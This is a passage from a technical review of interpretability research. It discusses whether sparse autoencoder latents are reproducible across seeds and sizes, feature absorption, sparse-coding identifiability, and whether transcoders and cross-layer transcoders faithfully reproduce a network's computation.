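If an SAE's latents are the network's own units, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them again. Researchers can check this without labels or knowledge of the true features. They train the second SAE with a different random seed or number of latents, then compare the two sets of latents.

For the argument to work, the network must have a single correct set of units, and they must be of the kind that SAEs are designed to find. The training loss must also be lowest for the dictionary that contains them, and training must get close to that minimum. If two runs disagree, at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Agreement is ambiguous too, because it could come from using the same tool and data rather than from the network.

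### Retraining with a new seed

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. An SAE's latents have no fixed order, so they had to pair them up before comparing them:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in one SAE and every decoder direction in the other.
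2. Use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.
3. Do the same for the encoder directions.
4. Count a latent as shared if both pairings give it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Pairing each latent with its nearest neighbour gave almost the same results. TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on an MLP block of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. On Pythia, overlap fell when the SAEs had more latents or more of them could be active at once, and rose with longer training.

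Other researchers have found more agreement. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of equal size on GPT-2. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated the probability that each latent would reappear in another run.

| Study | Network | SAE design | Latents | Directions compared | Latents that recur |
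|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 | ReLU | 768 to 98,304 | Decoder | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | TopK | 16,384 | Decoder | about 75% on average |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | TopK | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | TopK | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |

The stricter matching rule probably explains part of the difference, but the design of the SAE also matters. In both studies that compared designs, ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. However, ReLU SAEs also tend to reconstruct less well. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, a ReLU SAE explained 83% of the variance, while a TopK SAE with about as many active latents explained 89%.

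Latents varied widely around the 75% average. About half reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and a tenth reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and more of them responded to fragments of words. Removing the unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. More training helped, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

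Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the resulting latents were stable, although many still had high interpretability scores. Stability therefore distinguished a trained network from a random one, which Heap and colleagues' fuzzing scores had not done.

Paulo and Belrose found that latents shared by more runs had better descriptions on average, but some unmatched latents also had very good ones. For example, one SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given only that description could tell with 86.5% accuracy which passages activated the latent. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of 0.10 and responded to something else. A single run therefore misses some interpretable latents. It is less clear whether it misses features of the network, because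 latents from random networks can be just as easy to describe.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They tested completeness by "stitching", which adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, that latent contains information the smaller SAE lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

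Stitching every combination would take too long, so the study used cosine similarity as a guide, counting a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Adding the novel latents from an SAE with 1,536 latents to one with 768 reduced the reconstruction error by almost 10%. One novel latent detected the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher. Small SAEs are therefore incomplete, which is unsurprising when a dictionary has as many latents as the activation has dimensions.

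Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, suggesting that they were combinations rather than atomic features. To break them down, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE represented each direction as a sum of about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. For example, it split the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time.

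This does not quite establish that the Einstein latent is a compound. The network might place Einstein near other scientists because the concepts are related, without building one direction from the others. The meta-SAE also has its own sparsity assumption, and it left 45% of the variance in the directions unexplained.

### Why sparsity can favour the wrong units

There is still good reason to expect compounds. Suppose a property c never occurs without a property p, just as a word can't be "short" without starting with S. Suppose also that the network represents p and c along perpendicular directions, each with size 1, and that p occurs in 25% of activations and c in 5%. An SAE with two latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly using either the dictionary {p, c} or {p without c, p with c}.

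| Activation | Frequency | {p, c}: active latents | {p, c}: penalty | {p without c, p with c}: active latents | {p without c, p with c}: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p only | 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p and c | 5% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The 1.41 is √2, the length of the combined direction. An ordinary encoder can produce the second dictionary, since ReLU(p − c) is 1 only when p occurs without c. So the second dictionary has the lower loss, although the network represents p and c separately. In the earlier example with two independent bits, the wrong dictionary had the lower loss only if the SAE had a spare latent, which it doesn't need here.

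In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained a small sparse autoencoder on artificial activations. It recovered all the features when they occurred independently. But when one feature (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped responding whenever the child was present, and the child's latent added both features' directions to the reconstruction. They call this feature absorption.

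The same thing happened in Gemma-2-2B, where one SAE had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S but did not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to a linear probe for "starts with S" as the first latent's was, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of information about the first letter. Switching it off reduced the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent.

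Absorption is harder to notice than ordinary feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one. For example, one SAE had separate latents for upper- and lower-case L, which a researcher can find and combine. In absorption, the main latent still looks like a detector for the whole category but has unpredictable exceptions. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it ignores cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature.

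Absorption lowers the loss whatever the seed, so independent runs could learn the same wrong dictionary. It also seems a poor explanation for differences between seeds, because allowing more active latents makes absorption rarer but reduced the overlap between seeds in Paulo and Belrose's experiments.

### Every design assumes a geometry

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that an SAE's encoder, like its penalty, builds in an assumption, because it restricts which concepts a single latent can pick out. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others.

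Suppose three concepts lie along the same direction at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. Any latent of this kind that is active at 2 is also active at 1 or 3, so no such latent can detect only the middle concept. The onion codes in recurrent networks, where a vector's size carries information, have this form.

A TopK SAE keeps only the most active latents for each input, which allows more flexible boundaries. But it keeps the same number for every input, so it works best if all concepts have about the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues tested this on five artificial clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. The TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when the number of active latents exceeded the cluster's dimension. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, the number of active latents adapted to the cluster.

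In a two-dimensional test of separability, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs each had a latent that perfectly detected a cluster far from the origin. For a closer cluster that no flat boundary could isolate, their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, never exceeded 0.5. The researchers then built a new design, SpaDE, which measures an activation's distance from a set of learned points and detected both clusters perfectly.

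SpaDE had an advantage in this test because it assumes that distance separates concepts, and the researchers had defined concepts as separate clusters. They don't present it as the best design in general. Nobody knows whether the concepts in a language model are mostly directions, clusters or curved surfaces. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts tools that treat concepts as directions with tools that treat them as points. Two designs could find different features even if each found the same ones on every seed.

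### When sparse coding has a unique answer

Suppose an activation x equals Dz, where D is a known dictionary and at most k entries of z are non-zero. The spark of D is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the standard sparse coding condition for z to be unique: if the spark is greater than 2k, no other code with at most k non-zero entries produces x. If two such codes produced the same x, their difference would have at most 2k non-zero entries and D would map it to zero, so the spark would be at most 2k.

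The earlier example on weak encoders used three directions in a plane that add up to zero, so their spark is 3. The condition therefore guarantees a unique code only when one direction is active at a time. With two active, d₁ + d₂ equals −d₃, so the same point has two codes. The code in that example was unique only because the amounts had to be positive.

When activations are noisy, the directions must also not be close to linearly dependent. The usual requirement is that ‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2k non-zero entries, where γ is a positive constant. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99, setting v to (1, −1) on those two directions shows that γ is at most 0.1. A small error in the activation can then cause an error ten times as large in the code.

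An SAE also has to find the dictionary. The strongest result here is from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). They assume that every activation is exactly x = Az, where A satisfies the condition on γ and z has at most K active entries, none of them negative. They also assume that every set of K features occurs together, in amounts that vary too freely to fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. Then, apart from reordering, no other dictionary of the same size can describe all the activations using at most K active entries each. Earlier theorems had already shown this. Peng and colleagues add that no dictionary of any size can do this with fewer than K, and that any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K for some activations.

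Real activations almost certainly don't meet these conditions exactly:

- With 16,384 features and K = 32, there are more than 10⁹⁹ sets of features that would have to occur together. Many can't, because some features exclude each other and others occur only with a parent.
- SAEs do not reconstruct activations exactly. The main TopK SAEs in the 96-seed study left about 11% of the variance unexplained.
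- An SAE's amounts can't be negative, so a feature with two signs needs two latents pointing in opposite directions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) names such pairs as a known obstacle to the classical guarantees.

A theorem about the best dictionary doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between features learned with different seeds to the many local minima in the SAE loss. The number of active latents also affects how many features an SAE recovers. In an artificial test with 128 known features, cited by Lamsiyah and colleagues, TopK recovered 98.4% of them with 20 latents active and 23.4% with 50.

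### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues call the features in z atomic. Their second theorem covers more realistic SAEs, which have too few latents and reconstruct activations only approximately. If K is right and no feature nearly always accompanies another, such an SAE still recovers the most common features. The guarantee covers every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all the features that don't fit into the dictionary. A larger SAE should therefore keep the common features of a smaller one and add rarer ones.

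One test of whether different sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find the same features used TopK SAEs with up to 131,072 latents on two models that turn a text into a single vector, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text had between 26% and 59% of their directions in common. For principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, the overlap was at most 15%.

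These results count against the view that SAE latents are arbitrary, but they are weaker evidence for atoms. The theorem does not predict the 70% figure. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the guaranteed number of features grows only with the square root of the dictionary size. All the SAEs also shared a design. Principal components are an easy baseline to beat, because they can rotate freely when several directions have similar variance. The theory has not yet been tested on the residual stream of a language model, which Peng and colleagues name as the natural next step.

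Most surprisingly, their account of splitting predicts that a parent feature lost in a medium-sized SAE should return in a larger one. The table shows how often the latent for "starts with a" was active on texts with four different beginnings.

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

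The larger SAEs also had more latents active at once, and the dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs had the same number active. Splitting may therefore come mostly from limiting active latents too strictly, rather than from dictionary size.

This seems to contradict the finding that wider SAEs absorb more, but the two theories make different assumptions. In the worked case above, p and c always had size 1, so a single combined latent was enough. If their sizes vary independently, one latent can't represent every ratio between them, so the SAE needs two active latents even if one of them is a combined latent. Using fewer latents than the limit also doesn't in itself lower the loss under TopK. A feature such as the first letter of "short" may be closer to the worked case, because the word always starts with the same letter.

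Even in this theory, hierarchies leave some freedom. For any λ ≥ 0,

z_p p + z_c c = (z_p + λz_c) p + z_c (c − λp)

Both sides have the same latents active on the same inputs, but the child's direction differs. The theory can therefore determine when a child's latent is active, but not its exact direction.

### Making SAEs agree

Several methods try to make SAEs more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues describe archetypal SAEs, developed by Fel and colleagues, as tying each direction to archetypes derived from the data. *Enforcing Orderedness* trains ordered latents so that the first few give a reconstruction and later ones refine it. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) constrains the SAE's weights. Gerasimov and colleagues trained many SAEs and used the directions that recurred most often to initialize a new one, which had nearly the usual reconstruction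 quality and far fewer unstable latents.

Constraining an SAE can make its latents more stable, which is convenient, but that stability is not evidence that the latents belong to the network. If someone fixed an SAE's directions in advance, every run would give the same directions regardless of the network. Agreement can also arise by accident. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed, so similarities between those SAEs may partly reflect their starting weights. Agreement is stronger evidence that the latents belong to the network when the runs differ in seed, data and design, and when SAEs trained on a random network don't show the same agreement.

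### Does each run sample from a larger set?

Runs could disagree without their latents being arbitrary, because a network could have far more features than an SAE has latents, and each run might find a different selection. If a run were equally likely to find any feature, an overlap of 42% would mean that the 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M came from a pool of about 78,000 features.

The nine-seed experiment of Paulo and Belrose rules out this simple version. If each latent had an independent 42% chance of appearing in any other SAE, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight others, but about 35% of latents appeared in only one SAE. A mixture fits better, in which nearly every run finds the common features and the remaining latents come from a pool so large that two runs rarely share one. Latents that recurred in every run tended to be active often, and many that never recurred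 were rarely active. The number of shared features can also grow while the percentage falls. For example, 42% of 32,768 is about 14,000, while 30% of 131,000 is about 39,000, although these figures come from different networks.

The pool of features that SAEs draw from may not consist of separate features. Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds almost always found the other 80, but a latent for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions describe a plane equally well, so different runs learned different sets. The circle of weekdays could cause the same kind of disagreement, even though the circle itself is a stable property of the network.

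In GPT-2, the unstable directions from one run also described those from another well. This is limited evidence of agreement, because the directions filled roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and any random direction would lie mostly within a region that large. Still, Barez and colleagues report that broad groups of related latents may be more consistent across seeds than individual latents. *PhysSAE* (2026) found something similar in networks that solve differential equations. Matched latents from different SAE seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but the measured localisation of causal effects stayed stable when the researchers retrained the networks.

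## Whether transcoders compute what the network computes

A transcoder does some of the network's computing itself, so it can be mechanistically unfaithful, matching an MLP block's outputs but computing them by different steps. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) argues that researchers underestimated how much changed when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. A poor SAE dictionary makes a network's computation hard to follow, but a transcoder with clear latents and a small error can still give a false account of that computation, one that breaks down on unfamiliar inputs.

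This contrast makes SAEs look slightly better than they are, because the three-latent SAE for the copying network also suggested a computation that never happened. That error came from reading a description of activations as a description of what the network does, which is what a transcoder is meant to provide.

An ordinary transcoder has little freedom to compute something different from what the network computes. It replaces one MLP block, has a single non-linear step, and must match the block's output before the next block begins. Olah points out that two sorting programs would probably be the same program if their memory had to match after every operation. Even with a single step, though, a transcoder has some freedom to compute the output differently.

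### A latent for a repeated data point

Olah's toy network computes the absolute value of each number in its input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, each xᵢ is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the right latents, two for each coordinate. Olah then made a fraction of the inputs identical, all equal to p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The network treats p like any other input, but the transcoder grew a latent for it, which contributes

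p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output. Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2. On the repeated point, p·x is 3, so the latent's activity is 1 and it writes p, which is the correct answer. On most other inputs x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is below 2, so the latent is silent.

The sparsity penalty explains why the transcoder learns a new latent for p. Three of the correct latents must be active to reconstruct p, but the new latent can do it alone. Olah's penalty applies a tanh to each latent's activity, and because tanh levels off, the penalty roughly counts active latents. Using the new latent therefore lowers the penalty only if the three correct latents are inactive on p, and in the trained transcoder they had rotated so that they were.

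The transcoder and the network differ near the repeated point. Given the input (0.9, 1, 1, 0, …), the network returns it unchanged. If the ordinary latents are inactive, the transcoder computes 2.9 − 2 = 0.9 and returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0, …).

Whether such latents form depends on the product of how often the point recurs and the strength of the sparsity penalty. In the main demonstration, 5% repetition was just enough for them to form. Researchers can't discard latents just because they look like memorisation. Language models memorise some of their training text, and a faithful transcoder should have latents for that text.

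### Matching the gradients

One way to detect the wrong mechanism is to compare Jacobians. A block's Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. At p, the first three rows and columns are:

| | Network | Transcoder with the memorising latent |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| y₂ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| y₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The outputs agree at p, but in the transcoder every output depends on all three inputs. Olah therefore adds a penalty to the training loss:

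‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two Jacobians, which is 6 in the table. Computing whole Jacobians would take a lot of computation in a large model. But for a random vector v with independent entries of variance 1, the average of ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖² equals this sum, and each term takes little computation with backpropagation.

Unlike the weights, the Jacobian stays the same when we reorder a block's neurons, or double a ReLU neuron's input weights and halve its output weights, neither of which changes what the block does. For a ReLU block, the Jacobian is the sum of each active neuron's output weights times its input weights, so it also records which neurons were active together.

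In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising latent, but the latents for the first three coordinates remained slightly rotated. A transcoder could still get around the penalty with a latent that has large weights and a very negative offset. Such a latent can be barely active and yet have a steep slope, so it can correct the Jacobian while adding almost nothing to a penalty based on activity. A tanh penalty reduces this problem because it penalises small activity more heavily. Olah also suggests penalising the size of each latent's contribution to the Jacobian.

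If the network uses superposition, a transcoder shouldn't match its Jacobian perfectly. Suppose a feature is spread over ten neurons, each of which also helps to represent other things. When only this feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for the feature and nine small ones for the neurons' other roles. A transcoder that reproduced all ten would be copying interference unrelated to the current input. So the penalty should push transcoders towards the network's Jacobian without forcing an exact match, but nobody knows how close the match should be. Olah presents this as preliminary and asks readers to hold it with low confidence.

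### Skipping a step

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has much more freedom, because its latents can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the risk on a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. The first MLP block has four neurons:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
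- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and both are 0 otherwise. Neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second block has one neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d.

A CLT with 32 latents per layer, trained on all 16 inputs with a strong enough sparsity penalty, reconstructed the outputs of both blocks perfectly, but no latent in its second layer was ever active. Eight latents in the first layer acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly.

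A simpler lookup table, built by hand, shows how this can work. The latent ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 on the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 on the other fifteen inputs. It can write 1 to e and g in the first block's output, and 1 to i in the second's. Eleven similar latents cover the other inputs on which any neuron is active. At most one latent is active on any input, and the second layer needs no latents.

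We can see the difference by intervening. On (1, −1, 1, −1), the network has e = g = 1 and so i = 1. If we delete e before the second block reads it, i becomes ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. In the lookup table, i doesn't depend on e, so it stays 1. An ordinary transcoder for the second block could not take this shortcut as easily, because it must work from that block's own input. The researchers also trained ordinary transcoders, and the one for the second block read only e, f, g and h.

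The CLT's penalty favours the shortcut. In the version Ameisen and colleagues use, it is

λ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖Wᵢ‖ aᵢ)

where aᵢ is the latent's activity and Wᵢ joins all of its decoder vectors into one long vector. The lookup latent has to be active anyway to write e and g, which gives Wᵢ a length of √2. Writing i as well increases the length to √3, or by 0.32. A separate latent for i in the second layer would have a length of 1. More generally, writing equally strongly to N layers multiplies the length by √N, while N separate latents cost N times as much. The tanh makes the extra length cheaper still, and a TopK limit charges nothing for it.

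A shallow network normally needs many more units to imitate a deep one, but a CLT can still take such shortcuts because its dictionary is very large and the penalty applies to active latents, not dictionary size. Sixteen inputs fit easily in a lookup table. The researchers acknowledge that in a real language model the table might be too large, which would force the CLT to learn the intermediate steps.

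One commenter on an early write-up objected that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions on new kinds of input. The commenter asked for a test with values other than 1 and −1. The hand-built lookup table fails such a test. On (2, −1, 1, 1), the network computes e = 2 and i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1, but none of the table's latents that write to i are active, so the table gives i = 0.

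The researchers liked the suggestion but rejected the definition, because two methods of multiplication can agree on every pair of numbers and still be different methods. The disagreement has little practical effect here. Deleting e between the blocks gives the second block an input it would never normally receive, so an intervention is itself a test on unfamiliar inputs inside the network.

The researchers' preferred fix is to measure the decoder's length separately for each layer and add up the results, so that the penalty grows in proportion to the number of layers a latent writes to. They had not tried it, but another commenter had tried something similar on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active latents were distributed over the layers. They also propose letting each latent write only to the next few layers, which would block the longest shortcuts but still allow those that skip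 a single step.

### Evidence from language models

If CLTs take shortcuts in real models, their activity should shift towards early layers. The researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 with 10,000 latents per layer and otherwise matched settings. The CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in its first layer as in later ones, while activity in the per-layer transcoders was about even across layers.

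They then used existing transcoders for Gemma 2 2B to trace which latents contributed to the most likely next token. With per-layer transcoders, the contributions built up steadily from layer to layer. With the CLT, nearly all the contributions came from the first two layers. This comparison is less controlled than the one on GPT-2 because different groups trained the two tools.

A CLT that works as intended should also produce an early shift. It is meant to replace a chain of near-identical latents, each passing the same information to the next layer, with a single latent. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders show a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, which the CLT reduces to latents in layer 1. The per-layer transcoders also show Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other, but the CLT does not show this interaction.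 Ameisen and colleagues say that if the interaction exists in the original model, the CLT is unfaithful here.

The same ambiguity affects one of the main arguments for CLTs, that they give shorter paths. On one prompt, the average path from input to output passes through 2.3 links with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths are easier to read, but we can't tell from path length whether the CLT removed repetition or a step of the computation.

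The most detailed comparison concerns the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer transcoders suggest that this prediction combines two processes, one promoting forms of "sell" and the other promoting present-tense verbs because the text is a list of them. The CLT suggests that the model looks up the memorised word and hardly uses general grammar.

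Outside the licence, the present-tense latents were active in 11 of 20 new texts containing lists of present-tense verbs and in none of 20 controls. Steering against them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and it had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The researchers could not find a counterpart to these latents in the CLT.

This is good evidence that the CLT missed something the model can respond to. It doesn't show conclusively how the model completes the real licence, because a direction can control an output that the model normally produces in another way, as with the carry variable in addition. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT might be right and the intermediate step might be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

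### How closely replacement models follow the original

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder of ten million latents. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They selected prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so that easy tokens would not inflate the result. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still gave about 50% as the standard figure for full replacement.

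Agreement can be far higher on a narrow task. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on prompts from the paper's own task. That makes the replacement a reasonable tool for that task, but it is little evidence of how a replacement would do on ordinary text.

For a single prompt, researchers add correction terms that make the outputs match whatever the latents are like, so the test must be whether the two models respond alike to a disturbance. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both models in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, these had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the error in their size was already about 0.4 of the squared change. The errors compounded over further layers, sometimes catastrophically for the size of the effect. Larger dictionaries matched the direction slightly less well,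 so scaling up alone doesn't seem to fix this. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results.

Tests of individual paths were more encouraging. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off one latent and measured the effect on later ones, the size of the effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the CLT predicted. Some of this agreement is nearly automatic. If the CLT implies that latent A excites B and that B excites C, inhibiting A with attention frozen will almost certainly reduce B, because the prediction and the experiment use the same fixed weights. The researchers point out that only the effect on C tests the claim. In their case studies, they also usually tried intervening at several layers and reported the layer with the largest effect.

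Researchers can also train a replacement to work with the original's later layers. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) adds transcoders to a base model's MLP blocks so that the result imitates a second, target model. Besides the usual reconstruction error, the loss includes "bridging" terms, which feed one model's activations through the other's remaining layers and compare the final predictions. This should make errors compound less. It would not remove Olah's memorising latent, because that latent's output on the repeated point is correct and the bridging terms would not penalise it.

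### Latents that copy neurons

Olah's test compares whole Jacobians. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) attribute the agreement between the Jacobians mostly to the transcoder latents that copy individual neurons.

Most current language models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights. These produce two numbers, g and u, and the neuron's activity is σ(g)u. When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to g, so the activity is roughly

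gu = ¼(g + u)² − ¼(g − u)²

The neuron is strongly positive when g + u is large and strongly negative when g − u is large. It therefore has two preferred input directions, the sum and the difference of its two weight vectors, so Shabalin and Piotrowski count it as two units. They call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above a threshold (usually 0.6 or 0.7) with the same unit.

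Across 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but are active far more often than other latents. The paper's headline claim is that they account for over half of the activity in late layers. With a threshold of 0.7 and an average over the second half of each model, their share ranges from 14% to 59% and is over half in seven of the 13 transcoders. With a threshold of 0.6, measured two-thirds of the way through each model, it ranges from 38% to 83%. The share is usually lower in early layers.

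At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian has a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the real one. The neuron features alone give the same figure, while all the other latents together give about 0.05. Other layers and larger Gemma models show much the same pattern, except in the last few layers.

Given Olah's argument about superposition, a low similarity is not in itself a failure. His argument also implies that a latent capturing a genuine feature spread over ten neurons should match the Jacobian's one large component, so the measure need not favour neurons, even though an MLP's Jacobian is by definition a sum over them. The other latents contribute so little that either few of them capture such features or this picture of superposition is wrong.

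Shabalin and Piotrowski next trained pairs of TopK transcoders on the same layer with different seeds and counted shared latents with the same 0.7 threshold Paulo and Belrose used for SAEs.

| Latents in the transcoder | Shared between seeds | Neuron features | Both | Neuron features among shared latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 74% |
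| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 48% |

The largest transcoder has about thirty times as many latents as the smallest, but only about twice as many shared latents. It has 22,000 shared latents, only slightly more than the 20,480 units the layer's neurons provide without any training.

Many of the other latents had hardly learned a direction. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 latents, the encoder directions of neuron features were roughly perpendicular to their random starting directions after training. The other latents had a median similarity of 0.48 to their starting directions, which is very high in 2,560 dimensions. This fits the finding that SAEs with frozen random directions can score surprisingly well.

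JumpReLU transcoders behaved differently. One with 262,000 latents had 13,000 neuron features, but 67,000 of its latents recurred across seeds. At least four-fifths of the recurring latents were therefore not copies of neurons. Most of the transcoder's active latents had also moved well away from their starting directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for the recurring latents that are not copies of neurons.

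The main Jacobian measurements come from JumpReLU transcoders for Gemma, but the strongest results on seeds and starting directions come from TopK transcoders. The three results together therefore don't show that everything except the neuron features is noise. In JumpReLU transcoders, many other latents are reproducible and were clearly learned in training. The open question is why similar latents add so little to the Jacobian.

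### Do we need the transcoder?

If the faithful part of a transcoder consists of copied neurons, researchers could study the neurons directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) finds neuron circuits that are as sparse and faithful as circuits of SAE latents. It also repeats a CLT case study using the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B instead, and reports similar results.

Ameisen and colleagues found neurons worse than transcoders on every measure they tried. Shabalin and Piotrowski confirm this for a simple method that keeps only a block's most active neurons. But after they trained a linear correction to the method's output, its next-token predictions were closer to the original model's than the transcoders' were, though its reconstruction error was still higher. They infer that part of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting behaviour. The comparison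 is not quite fair, because they trained the correction partly to match the original model's predictions, and the transcoders had no such training. On their measure of how completely a circuit explains an output, the public Gemma transcoders did better than neurons at practical levels of sparsity.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's arithmetic experiment also gives mixed evidence. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, and switching these off reduces accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. In one transcoder, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents that write to the same part of the activation, 63 of which closely matched neurons. Removing all 87 reduced accuracy to 30.6%. Removing only the 24 that did not match neurons had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artifacts of training. But removing only the 63 left accuracy at 75.2%. The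 24 therefore seem to matter a lot once the 63 are gone, which is hard to reconcile with their being artifacts.

The best case for latents that don't copy neurons comes from bigrams, pairs of words such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best single latent or neuron for detecting each of 1,500 bigrams, then looked at the text on which it was most active. This text contained the bigram 75.6% of the time for the Gemma transcoder and never for neurons. The difference doesn't show up in standard probing tests. A probe using eight neurons could detect the bigrams almost perfectly, and neurons matched or beat transcoders on the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had used to test SAEs.

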